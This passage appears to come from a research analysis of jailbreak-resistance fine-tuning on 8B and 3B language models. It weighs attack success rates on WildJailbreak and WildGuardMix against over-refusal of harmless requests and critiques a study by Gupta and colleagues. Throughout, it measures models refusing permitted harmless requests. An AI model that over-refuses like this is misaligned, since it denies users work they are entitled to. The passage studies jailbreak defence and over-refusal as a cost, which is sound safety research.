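To lower the random-half copy's answer rate on disguised harmless requests from 70% to the hardest-half copy's 51%, the program must reject about 27% of requests (1 − 51/70). This also lowers the random-half copy's attack success rate from 7.9% to about 5.8% (7.9% × 51/70). At equal over-refusal, the hardest-half copy's attack success rate is 0.7 points lower, a quarter of the original gap.

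A developer could also equalise over-refusal by changing the number of harmless prompts in the training data. The random-half copy trained without harmless prompts allows 3.1% of attacks and refuses 78.6% of disguised harmless requests. If results change linearly between the two random-half copies, a copy trained with fewer harmless prompts would refuse 49% of these requests and allow about 6.0% of attacks, which would make the lead 0.9 points. Training several copies with different mixtures would be better than assuming a linear change.

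Random rejection multiplies a and u by the same number, so it leaves a/u unchanged. This ratio is a quick way to compare all the copies, and lower is better. If the model receives equal numbers of attacks and harmless requests, the ratio is the number of successful attacks for every 100 harmless requests answered.

| Training prompts | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.8 | 23.5 |
| Plain harmless only | 18.9 | 14.3 |
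| Hardest half | 13.0 | 11.0 |
| Random half | 14.5 | 10.5 |
| Hardest half + harmless | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| Random half + harmless | 11.3 | 14.3 |

On the 8B model, training on a random half of the attacks without harmless prompts barely improved the ratio, from 14.8 to 14.5. Leaving the model untuned and rejecting 72% of requests at random would give nearly the same figures, though random rejection would be a bad defence in practice because an attacker could just send the request again. The 3B model's ratio fell by more than half, so it did learn to tell attacks from harmless requests better.

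Adding harmless prompts improved the ratio on the 8B model but not clearly on the 3B model. Every copy trained on both attacks and harmless prompts allowed more WildJailbreak attacks than its counterpart trained on attacks alone, so Gupta and colleagues overstate the result when they call the mixed copies strictly better trade-offs.

The results on WildGuardMix are worse. The untuned 8B model allowed 3.2% of the dataset's attacks and refused 20.2% of its disguised harmless prompts. The mixed random-half copy did worse on both, allowing 4.4% and refusing 39.8%. The mixed hardest-half copy allowed slightly fewer attacks than the untuned model (2.9%) but refused 51.2% of the harmless prompts. A developer who cared mainly about this test would do better to keep the untuned model.

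These ratios are uncertain because WildJailbreak's test has only 210 disguised harmless prompts. A copy that refuses 90% of them answers just 21, so a few more or fewer answers would change its ratio a lot. The 0.7-point lead could easily be due to chance. Gupta and colleagues also seem to have trained each copy only once.

The choice of harmless test can also change which copy refuses fewer requests. On the 8B model, the mixed hardest-half copy refuses more disguised harmless requests than the random-half copy but slightly fewer plain ones (14.3% against 16.7%). It refuses fewer harmless requests overall if fewer than about 11% of a chatbot's harmless requests look like jailbreaks. On the 3B model, the random-half copy refuses fewer of both kinds.

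### Does breadth teach the model to judge intent?

Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half caused less over-refusal because it covers a broader range of attacks. It includes easier attacks as well as hard ones, which might teach the model to make finer distinctions. If so, the result would be evidence that variety helps a model judge intent.

The comparison at equal over-refusal suggests the opposite. A model that made finer distinctions should allow fewer attacks while answering the same number of harmless requests, but the mixed random-half copy has the worse ratio on both models. The random half is also worse on WildGuardMix, with ratios of 7.3 and 8.4, compared with 5.9 and 6.5 for the hardest half.

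A simpler explanation is that easy attacks change the model less. Every prompt in the easier half of the 8B pool worked less than about 10% of the time, so the model already refused them most of the time and had little to learn. A copy trained on weaker attacks should refuse fewer requests, both harmful and harmless, and the mixed copies mostly fit that pattern. The random half spans a wider range of difficulty than the hardest half, but Gupta and colleagues didn't measure whether it also covers more topics or disguises.

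The evidence from other experiments is mixed. In the WildJailbreak study, adding plain harmful requests to the disguised ones made the training set more varied, but the model still refused about 54% of disguised harmless requests. This suggests a wider range of attacks doesn't teach a model which requests to answer.

Chen and colleagues' target-free LAT is the best example of variety accompanying lower over-refusal. Models trained with it refused fewer OR-Bench requests than models trained with targeted LAT. But its training data included OR-Bench prompts, which could explain much of the difference. Also, the variety was in the activations, so the result may not apply to varied attack prompts.

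Researchers could test which prediction is right by using the two attack sets proposed earlier, each with 1,000 effective attacks, one drawn from 10 clusters and the other from 100. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, without adding harmless prompts to the training data. They would then give both copies harmless requests written in the styles of all 100 clusters, and record refusals separately for the clusters that each copy's training set covered and those it left out.

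If a model learns to judge intent from varied attacks, the copy tuned on 100 clusters should refuse fewer harmless requests than the other copy, even in the 10 styles that both sets cover. It should refuse more in the other 90 styles if varied attacks widen the range of prompts that a model refuses. Both effects could occur together, and they might cancel out in a single average over all the harmless requests. Repeating the experiment with harmless prompts in the training data would show whether variety still affects refusals when the model also has examples of what to answer.
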